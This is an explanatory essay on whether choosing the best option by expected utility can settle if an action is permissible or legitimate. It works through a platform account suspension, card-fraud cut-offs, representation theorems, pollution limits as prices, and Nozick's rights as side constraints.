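# Judging whether an action is permissible or legitimate, and choosing the best option from a fixed set

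## Choosing the best option and asking whether to act at all

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. It starts from a set of options and a way of valuing their results, and recommends the option with the highest value. Moral, legal and political philosophers also ask a seemingly different question: whether an agent may do a certain thing at all, and whether this particular agent has the standing to do it. Some hold that finding the best option in a set cannot answer that question. Others think it is a comparison like any other, because refraining is itself an option that the agent can value along with the rest.

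The prevailing version of the theory has three components, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A utility function gives every consequence a number, higher for the consequences the agent prefers. A probability function gives every possible event a number between 0 and 1. A norm then joins the two. It identifies the value of an act with its expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed:

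EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

One of the encyclopedia's examples is deciding whether to crack an extra egg into an omelette. A fresh egg makes a large omelette, a rotten egg ruins it, and leaving the egg out guarantees a small omelette. The right choice depends on how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much worse a ruined omelette is than a small one.

### The suspended account

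Suppose a social media platform is reviewing an account that may be abusive. Its software estimates a 90 per cent probability of abuse. The platform can suspend the account, ask the holder for verification first, or do nothing. Its staff have assigned a value to each possible outcome.

| Option | Value if abusive | Value if innocent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | 10 | −20 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 |
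| Ask for verification first | 6 | −2 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9 |

Suspension wins, with verification fairly close behind and inaction a long way off.

The calculation has four parts. The three rows are the menu, or set of available options, which texts on optimisation call the feasible set or solution space. The 90 and 10 per cent are the probabilities. The objective is the quantity the platform tries to maximise, here expected utility, and the maximum is the highest figure in the right-hand column. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes much the same parts and adds constraints, which are rules that remove options from the menu before they are compared. If the platform had a rule against suspending anyone before verification, that constraint would remove the first row, and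 verification would have the highest remaining expected utility, 5.2.

The zero point and scale of the utilities in such a table are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent can multiply every utility by the same positive constant and add another constant to each without changing any choice. Adding 30 to every entry, for example, would make the whole table positive and leave suspension on top. So zero does not mark the border between acceptable and unacceptable results, and a negative utility does not mean that an option is wrong.

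The ranking does reflect much of what worries people about punishing the innocent. Suspension beats verification only when the probability of abuse is above nine elevenths, or about 82 per cent. Verification is best between that point and one ninth, and below one ninth the platform does best to leave the account alone. The ranking also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the staff had valued a wrongful suspension at −40 instead of −20, suspension would have scored 5 and lost to verification.

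### What a critic may still ask

A critic can accept every figure in the table and still ask whether the platform may suspend a person it has not heard. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) discuss a user whom a platform removed with no explanation and no chance to appeal. They point out that bureaucracies often have procedural protections against this, such as making decisions openly, using relevant information, and letting people challenge mistakes. Software that gives people no chance to reply can make mistakes its designers never imagined. In one automated assessment for state-funded care, a form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

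A hearing might matter because it improves the estimate, and the calculation can measure that benefit. If the platform could learn the truth immediately and with no loss of utility, it would suspend the account when abusive (10) and leave it alone when innocent (0). That policy has an expected utility of 9, two points more than suspending straight away, so a hearing can add at most two points as a source of information. Someone who thinks that people have a right to a hearing wants one for a different reason, and would ask for it even if holding it subtracted three points or if nothing the account holder could say would change the outcome.

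Laufer and colleagues write that the optimisation paradigm also takes the decision-maker's set of options as given and narrows the inquiry to comparing them. Their example is a regulatory fine, which a model may reduce to a single variable, the dollar amount, though real fines come out of long bureaucratic deliberation. In the platform example, somebody might suggest hiding the account's posts from strangers while a moderator investigates. If that is worth 9 when the account is abusive and −1 when it is innocent, its expected utility is 8, which is higher than that of suspension. The earlier arithmetic was correct, but it left out this option because nobody had thought of it or written it down.

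The critic may also doubt that the platform is the right body to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, gets to set bail conditions. Smith's being good at the job does not answer the question, since Joe might be good at it too. The platform may be able to point to its terms of service or to the law that lets companies run their own sites. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power with a proper basis, such as a company's lawful power to hire and fire, needs no second one, but they think the question reopens when the parties or the power changes. For example, COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that judges use in decisions about detention before trial, gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over those decisions that had previously belonged to the state. If the platform buys its 90 per cent from a contractor,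 someone can ask the same question about the contractor.

Suppose the platform has a second program, trained on human reviewers' past verdicts, which correctly forecasts that a reviewer would suspend this account. That forecast may not settle whether to suspend it. Barocas and colleagues distinguish software that learns to replicate people's informal judgments, such as a program that grades essays as teachers would, from software that learns to predict some outcome of interest. The 90 per cent figure is a prediction about the account itself, but the second program predicts a reviewer's conclusion, which could be wrong. Even if the reviewer would be right, a forecast of a verdict may not be an adequate substitute for one when no one has looked at the case.

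Calling suspension "optimal" does not answer any of these questions. Laufer and colleagues observe that a modeller who swaps "maximise" for "minimise" also gets an optimal solution, but it is the worst one, which here would be to do nothing. More generally, any decision is optimal given a small enough feasible set and a suitable objective. A defender of the calculation can accept this point about the word "optimal" and still reply that a sound objection must identify a cost or an option that the staff left out of the table, and that once they have added it, comparing the options is again all that is needed.

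### Permissible, obligatory, best and legitimate

The argument turns on four words that everyday speech often runs together. An action is permissible if it is not wrong to do, and several options on one menu can be permissible at once. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, makes the relation between the two exact. In the traditional scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, obligation is the basic notion:

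- An action is permissible when there is no obligation to refrain from it.
- It is impermissible when there is such an obligation.
- It is optional when there is no obligation either to do it or to refrain.

Every action is then obligatory, optional or impermissible, and only one of these if obligations cannot conflict. Logicians often picture this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. An action is obligatory if it happens in every world that is acceptable by the standards in force, and permissible if it happens in at least one of them. The standard system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, so an agent always has something permissible to do.

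Choosing the best option requires a ranking, while judging whether an option is permissible requires only a standard that it passes or fails. The best option need not be obligatory. In the encyclopedia's example, you must return a borrowed car to your friend by noon. Returning it with a full charge is permissible but not obligatory. Buying your friend dinner as well is beyond the call of duty, and it may be the best thing you could do. An option can also be permissible without being the best. The advice "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend" makes sense only if skipping is allowed and attending is better, so an optional action need not be a matter of indifference.

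Those cases leave open whether the best option can be impermissible. It can if suspending someone without hearing their side is wrong and suspension has the highest value of the platform's options. Anyone who thinks the best option is always permissible has to deny one of those two claims, most naturally by saying that the wrong done to the account holder should have lowered the value of suspension.

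An action is legitimate when someone entitled to take it does so through an acceptable procedure, whether or not the result is the best available. Stone and Mittelstadt use the word more narrowly. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who may hold a power from how that person should use it and for what ends, and they count only the first as a matter of legitimacy. Social scientists often call an institution legitimate when the public believes it is, a usage that goes back to Max Weber. The public can be mistaken, as it was when Enron and Volkswagen passed for upstanding companies before their misconduct came out.

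A decision can be good or legitimate without being both. Magistrate Smith's bail conditions are legitimate even if they are rather poor, while Joe might choose better conditions that bind nobody. Legitimacy does not guarantee permissibility either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports Philip Pettit's view that a state is just if the social order it imposes protects its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. On this view, a state can be either one without the other. John Rawls agreed that legitimate institutions could be unjust, but thought just ones were always legitimate. Both views allow that a properly constituted body can follow its procedures and still do something wrong.

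The reverse case, a permissible action that is not legitimate, is less clear-cut. If Joe has no authority to set bail, it is usually wrong for him to set it, even on terms the magistrate could have set without fault. But many permissible actions raise no question of legitimacy. Eating lunch early, for example, exercises no power over anyone, so nobody needs authority to do it.

A legitimate action is also not always obligatory. The magistrate may be free to choose any conditions within a range, and a platform entitled to suspend an account may have no duty to do so. Ronald Dworkin thought a state might be permitted to issue commands that its citizens had no obligation to obey.

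### Judgment, and five claims about it

Many writers say that the calculation lacks judgment, but they use the word in at least three ways. Two people who disagree about whether a machine can judge may therefore be talking about different abilities. Some economists use the word for estimating payoffs, as the platform's staff did when they settled on −20. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) calls this "the process of determining payoffs". In a philosophical tradition that runs through Kant, judgment means applying a concept to a case, as when a moderator considers whether forty sarcastic replies to one person amount to abuse. Some system designers reserve the word for deciding whether an action should go ahead at all, which *LERA* (Liu, 2026) treats as separate from optimisation.

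The distinction between choosing the best option and asking whether to act has a similar problem. People who defend it may be making any of five claims:

1. Form: a verdict of permissibility passes or fails each option, and no ranking can reproduce all such verdicts.
2. Explanation: what makes an action wrong is something other than the existence of a better one, even if the wrong actions and the lower-ranked ones always coincide.
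3. Origin of the options: somebody has to settle what the options are before comparing them, and does that by some means other than comparison.
4. Entitlement: whether an action is acceptable depends on who takes it and by what right, and not just on what follows from it.
5. Prediction: no forecast, whether of an action's consequences or of a competent person's verdict on it, amounts to a decision that the action may go ahead.

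Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. A believer in rights might concede that some ranking could reproduce all her verdicts, but still hold that suspending people without a hearing is wrong because it violates a right, not because it ranks low. She rejects the claim about form and keeps the one about explanation. Someone else might do the opposite, holding that value explains every verdict but that the verdicts change with the available options in ways no single ranking can capture. A threshold alone would not produce such verdicts. If a rule permits any option within two points of the best, suspension and verification both pass and doing nothing fails, but the rule still depends only on the expected utilities.

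Someone can accept the claim about the origin of options and still maximise everything once the list is complete. An engineer may believe that thinking of the fourth option took insight that no formula supplies, and then pick the option with the highest score. The claim can also be false where other claims are true. In a game such as chess, the rules fix the legal moves, but there is still a question of whether a bystander may make one.

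Likewise, a view about who is entitled to make a decision implies little about how they should make it. A voter can hold that only an elected council may set speed limits, and that the council should set them by maximising expected utility. Another person may think torture is wrong for reasons unrelated to its results, and equally wrong whoever does it. In that case, entitlement plays no part in explaining why it is wrong.

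Even someone who believes in maximising expected utility can deny that forecasts are enough to make a decision, because the calculation requires utilities as well as probabilities, and a forecast of abuse supplies only the probabilities. Someone who believes in absolute prohibitions can be comfortable with machines making decisions if they think that deciding requires only reliable recognition of forbidden acts. A program that forecast every reviewer's verdict without error would matter a good deal in an argument about prediction, but it would not settle who may suspend an account.

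## The case that every such question is a comparison of options

People who think that asking whether to act is one more comparison of options can accept that hearings, rights and authority matter. They can say that these make some options better than others, and that anyone who weighs them consistently is already maximising something. Their main support comes from representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences obey a few rules chooses as if maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls these theorems the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise expected utility.

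### What consistent preferences amount to

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published one such theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it puts four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets them out formally. In words, they are:

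- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or ranking them equal.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B in her eyes.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a 30 per cent chance of B at least as much as a 30 per cent chance of A when the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage.

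A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility for her, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The theorem gives a meaning to the figures in the platform's table. The best result there was suspending a real abuser, at 10, and the worst was suspending an innocent person, at −20. Asking an innocent person for verification scored −2, which means the staff think it exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best result and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. The axioms do not restrict what the staff may care about. A moderator may value hearings for their own sake, and if her preferences satisfy the axioms, her scores will reflect that value.

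One reason to obey the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man rates car B at least as highly as A because it is at least as fast, C at least as highly as B because it is at least as safe, and A above C because it looks better. He owns A. A dealer offers him B for A, then C for B, and he accepts both swaps. Because he strictly prefers A to C, he will then pay, say, $100 to swap back. He now has his original car and $100 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. A man who foresaw the whole series could refuse the first swap, but his preferences would still be circular. The example supports only transitivity, so the other axioms need their own defence.

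Continuity looks false to many people at first, because it implies that they would accept some small risk of death for a gain of $10. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries just such a risk. Independence is harder to defend. In a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
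|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because it is certain, and L3 to L4, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Within each pair the last column is the same, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money fits both preferences. A defender of the axiom can call the preferences a mistake, or can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. The second reply keeps the axiom but makes the theory more permissive, since almost any pattern of choice might satisfy it if the outcomes are described finely enough.

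Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do without them. An act, in his theory, assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns a comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable one to rain. His six axioms require that:

- the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive;
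- when two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers (the "sure-thing principle");
- she ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state;
- the size of a prize does not affect which of two events she would rather bet on;
- she is not indifferent between all acts;
- she can divide the states so finely that attaching a terrible outcome to any one part would not reverse a strict preference.

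If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, and her preferences determine a single set of probabilities and, once a zero and unit are chosen, a single set of utilities. Her bets reveal the probabilities, since someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. In principle, a moderator's choices could reveal both her probability of 90 per cent and her utility of −20.

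To get this result, Savage had to require preferences over acts that nobody could perform. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", there must be an act that produces that outcome even when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that outcomes have to be detailed for the axioms to be plausible, and that more detail means more of these impossible acts. Savage meant the theory for "small worlds", in which someone has already settled what the states and outcomes are.

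### Refraining as an option

The theorems apply to whatever options the agent has, and one of those is normally to do nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility, the acts in the standard framework form a partition, meaning that in every possible case the agent performs exactly one of them. A moderator who decides against suspending an account is therefore still choosing an option. So "should this happen at all?" appears to be a question about whether acting is better than refraining, and anyone who lists refraining as an option can answer it by comparing the two as they would any other options.

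The argument is useful for people who assume that inaction has no downside. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discuss a scan that shows a mass in a patient's liver, with a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. The doctor can order an invasive examination, which will identify a cancer with certainty and remove it if necessary. The examination is the safe choice here, because doing nothing could leave a cancer untreated. To decide, the doctor needs to know what doing nothing would lead to in each of the three cases, as well as what the examination would lead to.

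It is less clear that the argument removes the question of permissibility. Anyone deciding whether to act picks one option from a set that includes not acting, but they need not pick it by comparing the options' values. A chess player can choose a legal move without considering how good it would be to move her bishop like a rook. A ranking also can't show whether someone is free to skip a meeting that it would be better to attend, unless the defender adds a threshold for permissibility.

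The defender's best reply is that a reason against an action is also a reason for refraining from it, and belongs in the payoffs. Even the chess player behaves as though illegal moves were worth very little to her. If her choices are consistent, the theorems guarantee that some set of payoffs fits them. But this reply relies heavily on the payoffs, and the theorems show only that payoffs can be derived from preferences the agent already has.

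### Forecasts and payoffs

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model payoffs separately from predictions. An agent chooses an action without knowing the state of the world. Prediction provides information about the state, and what they call judgment is the process of working out how good each action would be in each state. Their main example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The decision would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was honest. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief.

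Suppose that approving an honest payment earns the bank 5 and approving a fraudulent one loses it 100. Declining an honest payment loses the bank 10 in goodwill, and declining a fraudulent one changes nothing.

| Option | Honest payment | Fraudulent payment | Expected payoff at 90% honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | −100 | −5.5 |
| Decline | −10 | 0 | −9 |

If there is a 90 per cent chance that the payment is genuine, the bank should approve it, because it expects to lose money either way but would lose more by declining. If p is the probability that the payment is genuine, approving has an expected value of 5p − 100(1 − p) and declining has an expected value of −10p. The two are equal when p is 100/115, or about 87 per cent, and approving is better when p is higher.

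*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general formula for such cut-offs. For the bank, the cut-off is the cost of wrongly approving a payment divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly declining one, with each cost measured against the correct decision. Wrongly approving costs 100. Wrongly declining costs 15, because the bank loses 10 in goodwill and misses the 5 it would have earned. If the lost goodwill costs 50 instead of 10, the second cost becomes 55 and the cut-off falls to 100/155, or about 65 per cent. The bank would then approve a payment with an 80 per cent chance of being honest, which it would previously have declined on the same forecast, because it now puts a higher cost on insulting a customer.

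With either cut-off, the bank knowingly lets some fraud through. In Complex Systems' *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, Patrick McKenzie argues that for card fraud, "the optimal amount of fraud is greater than zero". This is a good example for the comparative view, because a bank that is never quite certain who is a thief could treat "never pay a thief" as an absolute limit only by approving nothing, which would harm its honest customers.

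The model also shows how little a forecast is worth by itself. Suppose a safe action always yields 6. A risky one yields either 10 or 0 in each of two equally likely states, and the agent thinks both payoffs equally likely in each state. Without more information, the agent chooses the safe action, because the risky one yields only 5 on average. A perfect forecast of the state changes nothing, because the risky action's expected payoff is still 5 in either state. Knowing the payoffs without a forecast raises the agent's average to 7, because a quarter of the time the risky action turns out to yield 10 in both states. With both the forecast and the payoffs, the agent averages 8. These figures assume that judgment takes no time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that it does take time, so an agent will sometimes do better to settle for the safe action than to think further. They also assume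 that discovering the safe action's payoff takes almost no effort, but the liver scan suggests that this is not always realistic when the safe action is to do nothing.

If forecasts and payoffs are separate, an engineer has to decide where to put the payoffs. The engineer can train the program with heavier penalties for expensive mistakes, or train it only to give accurate probabilities and apply the payoffs afterwards. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, the second approach is at least as good for every decision that maximises expected utility. Suppose half of the bank's payments are 50 per cent likely to be honest and the other half 99 per cent. With the original payoffs, the bank declines the first group, approves the second and loses about 0.5 per payment. If training has blurred the groups together, the program gives every payment a 74.5 per cent chance of being honest. The bank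 then declines them all and loses about 7.5 on each, and adjusting the cut-off afterwards can't separate the groups again.

The main condition is that building payoffs into training makes fine distinctions less valuable to learn. Gans notes that this condition can fail for a common method of weighting errors, depending on the scale of the weights. Building the payoffs in can also be better when the people using the probabilities struggle to work out the right cut-off. Still, the result supports the idea that one general forecast can serve many users with different values, who each then compare the options themselves.

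### Limits as prices

Someone who believes in rights may object that some things are limits on the comparison and should not be weighed within it. Defenders of the comparative view can reply that a limit can be replaced with a penalty. Suppose a factory makes a profit of 10x − x² by discharging x tonnes of waste a day into a river. Without regulation it would discharge 5 tonnes, but the law allows at most 3. A regulator could get the same result without a legal limit by charging the factory 4 for each tonne. The factory would then maximise 10x − x² − 4x, or 6x − x², which is highest at 3 tonnes.

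The charge works because 4 is the rate at which the factory's profit would rise if the law allowed slightly more than 3 tonnes. The slope of 10x − x² is 10 − 2x, which is 4 when x is 3. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit. In this sense, a limit and a price can describe the same policy.

But they are the same only while the factory's profit function doesn't change. If demand rises and the profit becomes 12x − x², a factory paying 4 per tonne maximises 8x − x² and discharges 4 tonnes, which exceeds the limit. If demand falls and the profit becomes 5x − x², the limit no longer has any effect, but the charge still reduces the factory's discharge to half a tonne.

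| Profit before any charge | Discharge with no limit | With a limit of 3 | With a charge of 4 | Charge that matches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x − x² | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10x − x² | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 12x − x² | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A fixed charge therefore has the same effect as the limit in only one situation. To keep the effect the same, the regulator would have to change the charge whenever profits changed, and would already need to know the limit to calculate the charge.

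The defender can design a better price. If the first 3 tonnes are free and every further tonne costs 1,000, the factory will stay within the limit in all three rows of the table, and will keep doing so unless its profits become enormous. A rule against suspending people without a hearing can be turned into a deduction in much the same way. On the platform's figures, suspension beats verification by 1.8 points when the probability of abuse is 90 per cent, so deducting 2 points for skipping the hearing is enough to protect the account holder. At 99 per cent the gap is almost 3.8 points, so a 2-point deduction is too small. A deduction of more than 4 points would work at any probability, but only while the staff kept their other values the same.

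A bolder defender will say that the price was right. If each tonne of waste does 4 units' worth of harm, the factory ought to discharge more when its profits rise, and the fixed limit of 3 is the crude device. This is often a sensible way to think about pollution, but it is less attractive if the people downstream have a right to clean water. They may deny that a more profitable factory has a better claim to poison it. Which view fits the river cannot be determined by arithmetic.

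### Where the payoffs come from

All of these arguments depend on payoffs. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, observes that almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume the decision-maker knows these payoffs, and calls the assumption highly unrealistic. Few banks, for example, could say what it costs them in the long run to treat a loyal customer as a suspected thief. Prat's other example is a university that uses AI to choose its students. The software might forecast applicants' grades quite accurately, but the university does not know how admitting people with high grades affects what it ultimately wants, such as graduates who are inspiring, successful and ethical. He thinks analysing more data with AI will not answer this, and that the university will need theory or more qualitative methods.

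Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb agree that payoffs take work to discover. In their model, they assume that this work requires human understanding and is not a prediction problem, though they allow that people can program the answers into a machine once they have them. They also suggest, in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), that experience can help. A bank that declines honest customers will eventually find out how many of them close their accounts. But such experience shows the consequences of a decision better than it shows how much they should matter. For example, a platform could suspend a million people without learning whether they had a right to be heard.

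Having many assessments would not be enough either. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what might happen if AI made it very cheap to score things against a criterion. A company could then check a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, but somebody would still have to decide which criteria mattered and what to conclude when they conflicted. Hill treats this as a separate activity from scoring. The extra scores may also add less than they seem to. He cites a study in which nine AI judges together supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

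Payoffs meant to capture a moral objection create a difficulty for the defender, whichever way they are set. Suppose the platform deducts 5 points for suspending somebody without a hearing because its staff already believe that doing so is wrong. The comparison will then give the answer they wanted, but only by repeating a verdict they reached in some other way. If the payoffs instead come from something independent, such as money or people's welfare, the comparison can reach a verdict that the staff didn't build in. But it may then recommend the suspensions that the critic thinks are wrong, and the defender has to argue that the critic is mistaken.

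### Whether "as if maximising" explains anything

Representation theorems derive utilities from preferences, so nobody has to invent them, but the argument that relies on these theorems is open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into three premises: the axioms are genuine requirements of rationality; anyone who meets them can be described as maximising expected utility; and anyone who can be described this way really has those probabilities and utilities. Only the second premise is a mathematical result. The Allais problem casts doubt on the first, and the third does not follow from the mathematics, because the same choices fit other descriptions.

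Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.9 that an account is abusive and to degree 0.1 that it is innocent, and maximises expected utility. We could also describe her as having degrees of belief of 0.81 and 0.01, and as using their square roots as weights. She would make the same choices under either description, but under the second her degrees of belief add up to 0.82, which breaks the laws of probability, and she does not maximise expected utility by them. We cannot tell from her choices alone which description is true. Some defenders reply that having certain probabilities and utilities is just having the corresponding preferences. Others look for facts about belief, independent of preference, that would favour the usual description.

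Even if the usual description is true, it may not explain why an action is right. If a moderator refuses to suspend people without a hearing, her utility for suspending someone that way will be low. If utility only records her preferences, the number is low because she refuses, so it cannot be her reason for refusing. The axioms also govern how preferences fit together but put few limits on which ones to have, so a blackmailer whose preferences satisfy them maximises expected utility as successfully as the moderator does.

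The philosopher John Broome avoids this circle by interpreting utility as a measure of how good things are, not how much somebody prefers them. A low utility could then help explain why a suspension was wrong. But defenders who follow him can no longer work out utilities just by observing what people choose. They also have to show that goodness obeys the axioms, and to explain what is bad about suspending a guilty person without a hearing when the hearing would have changed nothing.

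## The case that some actions are ruled out before any comparison

Suppose the platform deducts 5 points for every suspension without a hearing, as a defender of comparison might suggest. A moderator then learns that a colleague is about to suspend two people without hearings, and that she can stop him only by suspending a third person without one. Her breach would lose 5 points and his two would lose 10, so the comparison favors suspending the third person. Raising the penalty to 500 doesn't change the result, because the losses would then be 500 and 1,000. Anyone who thinks she may not suspend the third person needs a limit that works differently from a penalty.

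### Rights as side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted two ways a moral theory can include rights. In what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", the aim is to minimize the total amount of rights violation, much as an ordinary utilitarian aims to maximize total welfare. In the theory he preferred, rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any aim, including reducing rights violations.

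Suppose Ann can stop Will from murdering two strangers only by killing Ben, who threatens nobody. A utilitarian of rights would have her kill Ben, since one murder is fewer than two. Nozick would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that the same constraint applies to Ann and to Will. Ann would break it by killing Ben, even though she would be stopping Will from breaking it twice. Nozick can accept that two deaths are worse than one and still deny that this settles what Ann may do.

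Constraints of this kind need not rule out every option. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* discusses a sheriff who could pacify a murderous mob by sacrificing an innocent man. The constraint forbids the sheriff to kill the man but doesn't require him to prevent every killing by other people, so he can refuse without violating it. If every constraint only prohibits actions, a person who does nothing satisfies them all. Conflicts become possible once people also have positive duties, such as keeping a promise to protect the people the mob is after.

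Nozick defended constraints on the grounds that people are separate. Someone can sensibly accept a painful treatment to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. If Ann kills Ben, he is harmed and other people benefit. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* illustrates the point with headaches. Suppose that giving Juan a severe ten-minute headache would spare five other people a mild one of the same length. Fifty minutes of mild headache might be just as bad as ten severe minutes, but no one person would suffer all fifty. Juan's headache would be worse than the one each of the others faced.

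The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two gaps in Nozick's argument. He accused utilitarians of imagining a social being that gains from Ben's death, but they don't need one. They can hold that it is always rational to reduce total harm, and that a painful treatment is a case where all the harm falls on one person. Nozick therefore has to show that benefits can outweigh harms only within a single life. Even then, he would have shown only that saving the strangers doesn't justify Ann in sacrificing Ben. He would still need to show that she would wrong Ben by doing it.

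Dufner (2011) sets out a dilemma in *Does the "Separateness of Persons" support Moderate Moral Side Constraints?* that makes that step look difficult. If separateness means that we can't add up different people's losses, we have no reason to save five drowning people instead of one, even when neither rescue would violate anyone's rights. The philosopher John Taurek accepted this conclusion and would have tossed a coin. Most believers in rights would save the five, but then they are adding up losses and need some other reason not to do so in Ann's case. They could say that Ann has a special responsibility for her own actions, but Dufner finds nothing in the separateness of persons that makes the agent's separateness matter more than the victims'.

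Nozick also left open whether someone could break a constraint to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses him of sliding between "to some extent" and "entirely". The charge is fair, since the separateness of persons might give Ben a great deal of protection without giving him unlimited protection. Portmore describes a constraint that could allow for this, which forbids killing an innocent person to save fewer than 1,000 lives. It is still absolute, because it forbids the killing as firmly at 999 lives as at two, but it covers a narrower kind of act. But it is hard to see how anyone could choose the figure of 1,000 without weighing lives saved against the wrong done to the victim. Rules about killing also leave it unclear what to do about a small risk of killing.

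### Why not break a limit to prevent more breaches?

Even someone who admires Ann's restraint may wonder why, if murder is so terrible, we should forbid the one act that would reduce the number of murders. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best result.

One answer, which Nozick favoured, concerns people's moral status. If Ann may kill Ben to prevent two murders, then others may use anyone in this way, including the two strangers. If she may not, all of them are inviolable. Will's victims keep that status because he acts wrongly in killing them. The constraint therefore isn't meant to reduce murders, and its failure to do so is no objection to it. This answer removes the apparent contradiction, but a critic can ask why the two strangers should value a status that does nothing to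 save them, when a different rule would have given them a claim to rescue.

Another answer, which Steuwer (2023) gives in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases constraints on the relation between an agent and the people she would harm. If Ann killed Ben, he would have a complaint against her in particular, whereas the strangers' complaint is against Will. Answers that focus on the agent must avoid turning the constraint into an aim of minimizing one's own violations. Suppose that yesterday Ann poisoned five people, and that she can now save them only by killing Ben. If she aimed to commit as few murders as possible, she would kill him. Johnson, in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, observes that making constraints relative only to the agent gives no guidance in a case like this, and proposes that they are also relative to the time of action. On this view, Ann must not kill anyone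 now, whatever she has already done.

A newer objection concerns what bystanders should want. Chappell, in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, starts from the natural thought that if Ann ought not to kill Ben, other people may at least prefer that she doesn't. He then compares four situations. Each ordinary murder counts here as a loss of 1.

| Situation | What happens | Value to a bystander |
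|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Ann refrains, and five people die | −5 |
| Six Killings | Six unconnected murders take place | −6 |
| Failed Prevention | Ann kills Ben to save the five, but they die anyway | At least −6 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Ann kills Ben, and the five survive | More than −5 |

Failed Prevention seems no worse than six ordinary murders, so its value is at least −6. Once Ben is dead, it matters enormously whether the other five survive, certainly more than whether someone prevents a single murder. One Killing to Prevent Five must therefore be better than Failed Prevention by more than 1, which puts it above −5. So the bystander has to prefer that Ann kill Ben. The numbers are only for convenience, since Chappell's proof compares the strengths of preferences without them.

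A believer in constraints might deny that Failed Prevention is as good as six ordinary murders, because Ann uses Ben as a means. But it would be strange if killing someone in an attempt to save five people were much worse than killing someone for no reason at all. The better reply is to accept that constraints apply to what agents do, not to what bystanders hope for. We might be relieved that the mob went home and still think the sheriff did wrong. Chappell calls this position "quiet" deontology and thinks it has a serious problem, because its supporters should hope that other people ignore it. A reader of his essay replied that supporters could still promote respect for rights, since violations that make things better are rare, and Chappell largely agreed. Chappell's argument does not remove Ann's duty, but it makes it harder to explain that duty by saying that everyone must respect Ben's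 dignity.
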